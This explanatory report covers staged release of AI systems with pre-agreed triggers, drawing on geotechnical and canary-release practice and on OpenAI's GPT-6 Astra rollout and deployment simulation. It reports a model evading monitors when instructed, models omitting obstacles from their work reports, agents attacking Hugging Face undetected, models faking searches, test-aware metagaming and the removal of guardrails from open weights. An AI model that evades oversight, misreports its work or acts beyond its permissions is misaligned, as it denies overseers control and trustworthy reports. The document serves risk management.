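# Staged release of AI systems with triggers and response actions agreed in advance

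## What the method consists of and where it comes from

In a staged release, a developer first gives a few users access to an AI system or allows a limited amount of use, watches how the system behaves, and then decides whether to widen access. In the stricter form, the developer also commits before each step to a prediction of how the system will behave, a measured value at which the developer must act, and the action itself. Civil engineers have long used a similar procedure, called the observational method, when they dig or build in ground that they cannot fully explore beforehand. Software engineers use a faster and simpler related method, the canary release.

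### The parts of a staged release plan

A plan has six parts: stages, indicators, predicted ranges, trigger levels, response actions, and a rule for widening or narrowing access. The following example, including all its figures, is invented to show how these parts fit together. A company has built an office agent, an AI system that sorts mail, drafts documents and books meetings for a user.

A *stage* is a step of the release with fixed limits on who may use the system, how much, and with which permissions. The invented company plans four stages of 100,000, 500,000, 5 million and 50 million tasks. These numbers measure *exposure*, the amount of use in a stage. Other developers might count it in conversations or in turns (single messages with their replies). Capping only the number of users would not determine exposure, since one office may give the agent ten tasks a day and another a thousand.

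A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which the system can go wrong. In the invented example, the agent acts outside the scope that a user granted. It might send a reply that the user only asked it to draft, or delete an appointment from a calendar that the user only opened for reading. An *indicator* is a quantity that the developer measures during the release to see whether a failure mode is appearing. In the example, it is the number of out-of-scope actions. The company forecasts 2 of them per 100,000 tasks. If that rate holds, it should count about 2 in the first stage, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and 1,000 in the fourth.

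Actual counts vary by chance, so before each stage the company states a *predicted range*, the interval in which it expects the indicator to fall. Even if the true rate is exactly 2 per 100,000 and errors occur independently, the first stage has about a one-in-seven chance of containing no errors. A first stage without errors is therefore weak evidence of a low rate. Later stages provide a stronger test of the forecast because they are larger.

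The *trigger level* is the value of the indicator at which an agreed action must follow. The company may set it at the edge of the predicted range, which is only a forecast, or elsewhere, depending on how much harm each event does. The *response action* is the measure that the company prepares before the stage and carries out when the indicator reaches the trigger level. The company might pause the release, withdraw the agent's permission to send mail, or order a *rollback*, which is a return to an earlier model version or to a narrower stage. The rule for widening or narrowing access states what evidence the company needs before it opens the next stage, so that the absence of an alarm does not by itself count as permission to continue.

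The company can express its uncertainty about the true rate of out-of-scope actions as a probability distribution over the possible rates. The *prior* is this distribution before the company updates its forecast with new evidence, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. *2nd generation of Eurocode 7* (Schweckendiek and Korff, 2026) explains that geotechnical engineers can treat monitoring data from a building site in the same way.

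### The observational method

Soil varies over short distances, and a site investigation samples it at only a few points. *What is the observational method?*, a guide from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, says designers ordinarily deal with this by applying a large factor of safety or by relying on experience of similar ground. It calls the first approach wasteful and the second dangerous, a judgment it credits to the American engineer Ralph Peck. Peck was quoting Karl Terzaghi, the founder of modern soil mechanics.

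Their alternative was to adjust the design during construction, based on measurements. *Adaptive Management in Geotechnics* (Finno, 2022) gives the example of an embankment that engineers raise in stages over soft soil. They cannot know beforehand how fast the soil will settle, because they are unsure how easily water passes through it and how far it compresses. They can correct the design using the settlement they observe.

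Peck set out the procedure in his Rankine lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). *The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his eight steps, which the middle column below condenses. The right-hand column is this report's own analogy, not an established use of Peck's method in AI.

| Step | On a construction site | In a staged release |
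|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore the ground enough to learn its general nature, pattern and properties, though not necessarily in detail | Test the system enough to learn its main failure modes |
| 2 | Assess the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable conceivable deviations from them | Estimate the most probable rate of each failure mode, and how much worse the rate could be |
| 3 | Base the design on a working hypothesis of behaviour under the most probable conditions | Fix the limits, permissions and safeguards of the stage on the expected behaviour |
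| 4 | Select the quantities to observe and calculate their anticipated values | Choose indicators and state predicted ranges |
| 5 | Calculate the same quantities under the most unfavourable conditions that fit the available data | Calculate the counts that would follow from the worst rate that the tests have not ruled out |
| 6 | Select in advance a course of action for every foreseeable significant deviation | Set trigger levels and prepare response actions |
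| 7 | Measure the quantities and evaluate the actual conditions | Count events during the stage and update the forecast |
| 8 | Modify the design to suit the actual conditions | Widen the release, hold it, narrow it or roll it back |

Peck emphasized the sixth step most. He wrote that engineers who have not pictured the possible outcomes and prepared a course of action for each pay the method no "more than lip service". A monitoring team with excellent instruments but no prepared responses would not meet his standard.

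The second and fifth steps call for calculations with both the most probable rate and the most unfavourable rate. For the invented office agent, the most probable rate is 2 out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks. The most unfavourable rate is higher and depends on how much testing the company did before release and how closely the tests resembled office work. Each rate implies a set of counts for each stage. A stage can show which rate is closer to the truth if the two sets are far apart. If they overlap heavily, the company will finish the stage about as uncertain as it began, and it should know that beforehand.

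Engineers disagree about which of the two conditions should govern the start of the work. Peck's third step begins from the most probable conditions and keeps corrective measures in reserve. O'Brien and colleagues advise against this because people from different disciplines rarely agree on what the most probable conditions are, and because starting from them would usually cost more in the end than a conservative start, as the tunnelling engineer Alan Muir-Wood observed in 2000. O'Brien and colleagues have typically begun near "characteristic" conditions, the more cautious assumptions of ordinary design under the European code, and then relaxed the design as measurements allowed, an approach they call progressive modification.

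The excavation for the western ticket hall at Tottenham Court Road station in London is an example of the cautious order. By the third stage of digging, the ground had moved less than the engineers had predicted. They updated their model with the measurements and concluded that they could leave out the lowest level of struts (the props that hold the walls apart), which saved four weeks and £715,000, according to ICE. An AI developer following the same order starts with a narrower stage than its best forecast would justify and widens the release only when evidence supports it. Most changes of plan then loosen restrictions, and a developer that has guessed wrong finds out while few people are using the system.

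O'Brien and colleagues report decades of safe use of the observational method on complex projects, but acknowledge that flawed applications have led to failures. Much of the evidence comes from case histories written by engineers who practise the method, and Schweckendiek and Korff call for more of these, including failed cases. CSIC's *The Observational Method*, from a research centre at Cambridge, describes the approach as rarely used and attributes this to problems with contracts, monitoring, site management and training. The record shows that competent teams can make the method work, but it includes no success rate that a developer of AI systems could use.

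### What Eurocode 7 requires before construction starts

The first generation of Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, was published in 2004 and was the first code of practice to explicitly permit the observational method. Clause 2.7, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, contains five requirements that engineers must meet before construction starts.

1. They establish acceptable limits of behaviour.
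2. They assess the range of possible behaviour and show an acceptable probability that the actual behaviour will stay within the limits.
3. They devise a monitoring plan that will reveal whether it does.
4. They make sure that the instruments and the analysis are fast enough for the pace at which the situation could change.
5. They devise a plan of contingency actions for the case in which the limits do not hold.

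Once work begins, they must assess the results at appropriate stages and carry out the planned actions if the behaviour exceeds the limits.

The first two requirements separate what is acceptable from what is likely, and a release plan needs the same separation. In the invented example, even if the forecast of 2 per 100,000 is exactly right, there will be about 1,000 out-of-scope actions in the fourth stage. The company may have predicted that number correctly, but it and its users may still be unable to tolerate it. The fourth requirement is easy to overlook in software. If reviewers need a week to decide whether a logged action was out of scope, another week of exposure accumulates before anyone can respond.

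The second generation of the code will fully replace the first by 2028. Schweckendiek and Korff quote its clause 4.7, which requires more preparation. Engineers must draw up "design variants", complete alternative designs that together cover all foreseeable responses of the ground, and must verify each one against both collapse and loss of serviceability. They must also define threshold values at which they apply contingency measures, each set a safety margin short of the value that the structure must not exceed. The clause also bars the method wherever monitoring cannot detect a failure in its early stages. In an AI release, the counterpart of a design variant is a configuration that the developer has already tested, such as the office agent without permission to send mail. A company that has only noted "restrict permissions if necessary" has no such variant, because nobody has checked how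 the agent behaves after losing a permission.

### Limits of the comparison

Ground and AI systems differ in ways that weaken the analogy. A retaining wall usually bends by measurable amounts before it is in danger, so engineers can read a trend from day to day. The office agent's indicator is a count of separate events, and most tasks add nothing to it, so a trend takes far more use to appear. Widening a release also changes both the amount and the kind of use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, notes that large deployments with diverse users can bring out previously unidentified capabilities and limitations. A forecast based on the first thousand offices may therefore not hold for the next hundred thousand.

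Some writers doubt that this kind of engineering practice carries over to AI at all. A note on the forum LessWrong recommended the post *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* for its explanation of why the things that make such engineering succeed are hard to transfer to AI safety. One commenter broadly agreed for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of work), but pointed out that much safety work on present systems such as ChatGPT consists of writing a long specification of how the model should behave. This matters for staged release because a developer can count departures from correct behaviour only where somebody has defined it. The office agent's indicator works because the permissions each user grants supply that definition. For vaguer failures, such as bad advice, the developer would have to write one first.

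### Canary releases and GPT-2

Software companies developed a similar practice separately. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guidance for engineers who run large online services, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The name comes from the caged canaries that the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed for detecting gas in mines. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) describes how a new version of an application first serves a small portion of live traffic while engineers analyse its behaviour. After the evaluation, according to the article *Canary analysis* (2018), the process may extend the change to the whole service, undo it or alert a human.

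Software engineering also has precedents for triggers agreed in advance. The article *Canary Release* credits the company IMVU with pioneering a "cluster immune system", which monitors business metrics and automatically rolls a release back when one of them worsens by a statistically significant amount. That system has an indicator, a trigger level and a response action. But it detects deterioration, so it needs an earlier level of performance to compare with. An office agent that takes on work no previous version did has no such baseline, so the developer must supply a forecast instead. The timescale also differs. Engineers want a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours, which suits detecting crashes and falling sales better than detecting errors that occur twice in 100,000 tasks.

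In AI, the best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. OpenAI said it held the larger versions back because they could be misused, for example to mass-produce deceptive text. The steps gave the public larger models to download, whereas the steps in the office agent's release increase the exposure of a system that stays on the company's own servers. This difference determines whether a rollback is possible. OpenAI could not recall a version of GPT-2 after releasing it because, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out, a developer can no longer decommission a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

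### What agreed triggers add to a gradual rollout

Gipiškis and colleagues also describe the gradual release of access, in which a hosted system goes first to selected deployers (the businesses that build on it) and then to a wider group. They argue that this gives the developer time to find problems, and that problems that appear early may do less harm. Their description includes no forecast or trigger, and neither benefit requires one. Elsewhere in the same catalogue, they borrow from structural engineering in recommending a margin of safety between a model and a plausible dangerous version of it.

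A gradual rollout without triggers and responses agreed in advance leaves the hardest decisions until the results are in. Suppose the invented company expected 10 out-of-scope actions in its second stage and found 30. A product manager could argue that 30 errors in 500,000 tasks is a tiny share, that a few careless customers caused most of them, and that the next stage will settle the matter. These arguments may be sincere, but they are easier to accept when a launch date is approaching. If the company has already set a trigger level, staff only need to check whether 30 exceeds it. If it does, they take the agreed action while they look for the cause.

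The forecast also helps the company tell whether it has misjudged its agent. A count of 30 against a forecast of about 10 is evidence that it has, and casts doubt on the expected counts of 100 and 1,000 for later stages. Without a written forecast, the company could not recognise 30 as a surprise and might take it for the normal level of error in a new product.

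## Deciding whether a release can be staged, and dividing it

Trigger levels and response actions help only if the developer can still prevent most of the harm when an indicator reaches its trigger. This requires that the failure be visible before it becomes severe, and that the developer be able to act faster than harm accumulates and to undo the release step. The developer has to check these conditions separately for each failure mode, because a system may meet them for one and not for another.

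### Conditions for using the method

The invented office agent probably gives early warning of out-of-scope actions. Most will be small, such as an unwanted reply to a colleague, and a few may be serious, such as a payroll file sent to a stranger. If both have the same cause, the company can treat the frequent small errors as a warning of the rare large ones. There is no such warning when the first visible event is already a disaster, such as a user obtaining a working attack on a power grid from a model. The new Eurocode bars the observational method where monitoring cannot catch a failure early, and a release plan needs the same rule.

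A failure can also go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage tasks and OpenAI instructed it to evade them. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. The evasion result concerns what the model can do under instruction, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. It still matters for staging, because a low count of failures is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models that followed in November more often fail to mention obstacles they met when they report on their work. Users of an office agent that did this would not be told about the obstacles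 and would have little to complain about, so the company could not use complaints as its indicator.

Whether the developer can act fast enough depends on its staff as well as its software. A button that pauses a release in seconds is of little use until the staff know there is a problem. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

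Staging requires that a company be able to reverse each step, but not that it be able to repair the harm the step caused. The hypothetical company can, within minutes, withdraw the agent's permission to send mail, but it cannot retrieve mail already sent. The less of the harm it can repair, the fewer errors it should be willing to accept before reversing the step. Changing the design can sometimes help. If the agent holds each outgoing message for an hour and shows it to the user, many errors become harmless and the company learns about them sooner.

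### The exposure budget

A developer can estimate how much harm will occur before it stops a faulty release:

expected incidents before a stop = failure rate × tasks per day × days needed to detect, decide and act

Suppose the invented company forecasts 2 out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks, but its tests have not ruled out 20 per 100,000. The agent handles 50,000 tasks a day, and the company needs 3 days to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out. At the higher rate, the agent would take an average of 10 out-of-scope actions a day, or 30 before the company stops it. If these actions occur independently, the actual total would fall between 20 and 40 about 95% of the time, but a single faulty update could cause many at once and make the total much higher.

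The following figures, all invented, show how the total changes with the pace of use and the speed of response.

| Tasks per day | Days to detect, decide and act | Incidents at 2 per 100,000 | Incidents at 20 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| 500,000 | 0.3 (about 7 hours) | 3 | 30 |

The company can also work backwards from the number of incidents it could accept to the daily use it can permit, assuming the worst incident rate that the evidence still allows. If it could accept 6 incidents, it has to start at 10,000 tasks a day, and its first stage of 100,000 tasks will last 10 days. At 50,000 tasks a day, the same stage would end in 2 days, before the company could respond to anything. Only the cap on the stage would then limit the damage, to an expected 20 incidents.

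To run later stages faster, the company needs either better evidence or a quicker response. At 50,000 tasks a day, the fourth stage of 50 million tasks would take 1,000 days. Suppose evidence from the earlier stages has lowered the worst plausible rate to 4 incidents per 100,000 tasks. With a limit of 30 incidents and a 3-day response, the company can then allow 250,000 tasks a day and finish the stage in 200 days. To go faster still, it would have to shorten the response.

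Automation can shorten the response time for failures that software recognises. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort activity into permitted and suspect) that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Any failure that the classifiers miss still gets the slower response.

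The formula does not determine how many incidents are acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding this requires both technical and moral judgment, and that a company's safety engineers or managers should not make the moral judgment alone. In older fields a technical standard may supply the threshold, but they do not expect one to do so for new general-purpose AI. If a failure is so severe that even one case is unacceptable, the company can allow very few tasks before the stop. At a rate of 20 incidents per 100,000 tasks, keeping the expected number of incidents at or below one in a thousand would limit the company to five tasks. Small stages cannot control such a failure, so the developer has to prevent it by other means or withhold the capability that makes it possible.

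### Ways of dividing a release

A developer can limit who uses a system, how much they use it, or what it can do for them. Each limit affects what the developer will learn.

| Way of dividing | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults in daily work, with detailed reports from staff | Mistakes by untrained users, and attacks by outsiders |
| Vetted testers | How skilled people use powerful functions | Misuse by the people whom vetting excludes |
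| Random share of traffic | The failure rate among present users, with the remaining traffic for comparison | Rare failures, and effects that need wide use |
| Volume caps | Common failures, at a limited cost | Failures in long tasks and under heavy use |
| Limited tool permissions | Errors of judgment while the agent can do little damage | What the agent would do with the missing permissions |
| Withheld capabilities | How the rest of the system performs, and how often users try to get round the limit | The effects of the capability once many people have it |
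| Published weights | What outsiders find when they can inspect and alter the model | Most private use, because the developer has no logs |

The first stage is often internal use. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra for weeks before its launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, on jobs that included editing three hours of video footage and tracing a memory fault. Such staff may notice errors that an ordinary office worker would miss, and few of them will try to abuse the model. Because internal use carries its own risks, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it keeps to its instructions and limits) before staff could use it. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors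 the models' tasks and can stop them.

Volume caps protect against the failures in the exposure budget only if they limit total use. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* reports OpenAI's estimates that subscribers can send roughly 5 to 45 messages in five hours through its work and coding tools on the $20 Plus plan, and 100 to 900 on the $200 Pro plan. These limits apply per person, so total exposure still grows with every new subscriber.

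Customers can do part of the staging themselves by controlling tool permissions. OpenAI switched Astra off by default for enterprise customers and let their administrators restrict it to approved websites and applications and add more later. This suits cautious customers, but it leaves the developer with many small releases that have different settings. If the developer adds up errors across customers without recording their settings, a low total may only mean that most customers have not yet granted the riskier permissions.

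A withheld capability is usually still present in the model, so the limit works only as well as the safeguards that enforce it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards back up the model's own refusals. A developer should still count successful attempts to reach a withheld capability as an indicator, because they give users access to a stage that the developer has not yet opened.

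### Why early users may not represent later ones

Early users are rarely a random sample. They volunteer, pay more, or pass a check, and each of these probably affects how they use the system. When OpenAI widened access to Astra, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "as usual we will start with pro subscribers", according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. People on an expensive plan probably include many developers and heavy users. They may give the model harder tasks than later users do, or be better at recognising its mistakes, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

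In the invented example, suppose the first offices all use personal mailboxes, and the agent makes 2 out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks. Later customers also have shared mailboxes. It is harder to tell who has authorized what in these, and the rate is 40 per 100,000. If one task in ten involves a shared mailbox, the overall rate rises to 5.8 per 100,000. The fourth stage would then produce about 2,900 incidents instead of the expected 1,000, even though the agent has not changed.

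More tasks from the first offices would not have exposed this error, only made the company more certain of a rate that applies to personal mailboxes. The company could have recruited a few offices with shared mailboxes into an early stage and counted their errors separately. Recruiting this way works for differences the company can anticipate, but it works badly for attackers, who have no reason to join a monitored trial and may appear only when access is wide enough for them to go unnoticed.

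### Why publishing weights ends the possibility of recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete its own copy, publish a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one, but it cannot make them stop. The time needed to act in the exposure budget then has no upper limit, and the expected number of incidents keeps growing for as long as people use the model. The developer also loses most of its monitoring, because it no longer sees the tasks or the errors and learns of failures mainly from people who choose to report them.

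Results from a hosted stage may not hold after the developer publishes the model's weights. While hosting the model, the developer can check requests, stop tasks and close accounts. Someone who runs the published weights can leave out these protections and train the model further to remove its refusals. Security researchers who complained about OpenAI's restrictions say attackers already use open-weight models with their guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

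Some users value published weights because no developer can withdraw or restrict them. Forlini reports that Hugging Face, while responding to the July attack, turned to an open-source Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused to help. This is a reason to publish some models, but publication still cannot be reversed. A developer that wants to publish can stage the earlier steps of the release, and should base the final decision on tests of the model without its hosted safeguards.

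### How Recidiviz divides its releases

Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and for probation and parole services, has published an unusually specific plan for releasing a tool in four phases (Inagaki, 2026, *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*). The tool transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and picks out the important information. A note that wrongly records drug use could affect a person's liberty.

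| Phase | Trusted testers | Meetings per week | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | People check every output within two business days |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | 50 | People check every output, and an automated evaluator runs in parallel |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 200 | People check 10%, including all flagged outputs |
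| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | No cap | People check a statistical sample, and the automated evaluator checks everything |

The cap and the review deadline together limit the number of unreviewed meetings in the first phase. Twenty meetings a week is about four per working day, so only about eight can take place before a reviewer must have read the first. If officials make few decisions based on a note within two days, Recidiviz can correct most errors before they cause harm. But with so few meetings, Recidiviz also learns slowly. A serious error that occurred in 1% of meetings would appear about once in five weeks in the first phase, and about twice a week in the third.

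By the third phase, the tool handles ten times as many meetings as in the first, but people still review about 20 a week. The automated evaluator, a separate AI system, has to find most of the errors in the rest. The slow early phases also supply the human reviews that Recidiviz uses to train and validate the evaluator.

Reviewers mark an output BAD if it could lead to the wrong administrative response, and PARTIAL if it has significant inaccuracies that cause trouble but could not lead to the wrong response. The rates of BAD and PARTIAL outputs must each meet a threshold before the tool advances, and the thresholds become stricter with each phase. Inagaki writes that advancing "isn't a judgment call". A sustained spike in errors sends the tool back to the previous phase, and Recidiviz keeps criteria for rollback even after full release. Inagaki does not give figures for the thresholds or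 say how large or long a spike must be. The article describes the organisation's own procedure but reports no results, so outsiders cannot assess how well it has worked.

### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided the release of Astra both by user and by capability. The version for general use went first, on 3 September 2026, to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, the company's programme for vetted security work, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans began to receive it a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Plus subscribers followed within days. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", and OpenAI compensated paying users for each day they waited.

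OpenAI thus announced the next steps before the first group could have produced many results. A one-day stage can expose crashes and overloaded servers. It is too short for a company that needs three days to respond, as in the invented example, because the next stage opens before the company can act on what it saw. The weeks of internal use gave OpenAI more time to observe the model, but with a narrower group of people.

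OpenAI planned a slower release for Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring and handling severe risks. According to OpenAI, a model at this level, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them with little human direction. *Path to Astra* says that a small group of alpha testers would receive the advanced functions first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, the tier in which approved defenders use general-purpose models for work such as finding flaws and checking repairs. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* lists the programme's controls, which include identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

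OpenAI published the definition of the Critical level, several test results, and its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It gave only a general criterion for expanding access from alpha testers to Daybreak Blue. It told Forlini that it would monitor Astra's performance in the small group and widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Neither that statement nor *Path to Astra* specifies an indicator, a threshold, a minimum amount of use, a date, or a result that would make OpenAI narrow access again. OpenAI also declined to name the testers, who include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

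OpenAI has some reason to keep exact trigger levels secret, since an attacker who knew them could try to stay below them. That reason does not apply to the minimum length of the trial or to who decides when it ends. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later expands access because of evidence or because of demand. The limits also hinder defenders, which creates pressure to expand access. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

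On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the model went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for specialised cybersecurity models. On 17 November OpenAI released a general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, after holding back the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions because the new model is better at finding and exploiting flaws, and it concedes that the model is less useful than GPT-6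 Astra even for permitted security tasks. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra's advanced functions have reached Daybreak Blue.

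## Predicting the range of behaviour before release

To predict a range, a developer must forecast how often a failure will occur and estimate how wrong that forecast could be. The usual tests before release help little with either. Testers write difficult or hostile prompts, or collect prompts that made earlier models fail, and count how often the new model fails on them. These tests can show that a model is capable of a serious failure, but a model that fails on 5% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, or in one in a million.

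OpenAI has tried a more direct method, deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that real users sent to an older one. Some failures are too rare to appear even in a large simulation. For these failures, other researchers have developed statistical methods that work from smaller samples.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

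1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each kind. Here a grader is a set of instructions that another language model uses to judge replies. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
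5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The graders have to stay the same, because otherwise a change in the measured rate could come from the grader rather than the model. But then the comparison cannot reveal the graders' mistakes. A grader that misses half of all lies will probably do so before and after release, so the forecast may look accurate while both figures are too low.

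Williams and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the programming interface, and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about office work.

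The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This shows that the simulation can distinguish common failures from rare ones. The correlation could be this high even with large errors in single categories, because the actual rates varied so widely (for GPT-5.4 alone, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error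 as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases among the disallowed-content categories, the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so they could not indicate a direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

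A simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, predicted rates about as well. On GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the simpler forecast. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change. It can record both forecasts and treat a wide gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

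The dates of the forecasts also affect how relevant the results are to release decisions. The March forecasts, made before the release, did not clearly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank (p = 0.047) after the team corrected errors it found once it had seen the outcomes. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result does not count as confirmation. A developer has to decide whether to open a stage using the forecast it has at the time, so the March results are closest to its situation.

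The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the invented office agent's forecast were wrong by the same factor, the agent would take about 41 out-of-scope actions in its first stage instead of the predicted 2.

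### Where the errors came from

A simulation can mispredict a new model's behaviour because users of the new model ask for different things than users of the old one did, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations. This run used the real requests, so any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the setting. To measure the effect of the requests, they compared this run with the original simulation, which had used conversations with GPT-5.2.

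Differences between the test setting and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, which they say they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be more accurate, but they have not yet published a second blind test to confirm this.

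Changes in the requests will be harder to remove. Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use, and in the median category these changes were larger than those between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. In a staged release, a developer should therefore draw a new sample before each stage.

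### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a forecast based on that test will then underestimate how often it misbehaves. To check for this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. Separate monitors searched its reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for alignment and for metagaming, the researchers' term for any thoughts about how its overseers would judge it.

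| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The conventional tests were easy to recognise as tests, largely because of formats such as exam-style questions. The simulation avoids most of these cues because its messages come from real users. Its figures are still slightly lower than those for real use on all three measures, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

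Two of the three measures, and the graders for deception, also depend on a model's written reasoning being informative, and it may become less so. OpenAI reports that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. If graders catch a smaller share of a new model's deception than of the old one's, the forecast will show an improvement that has not happened.

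### Agents that use tools

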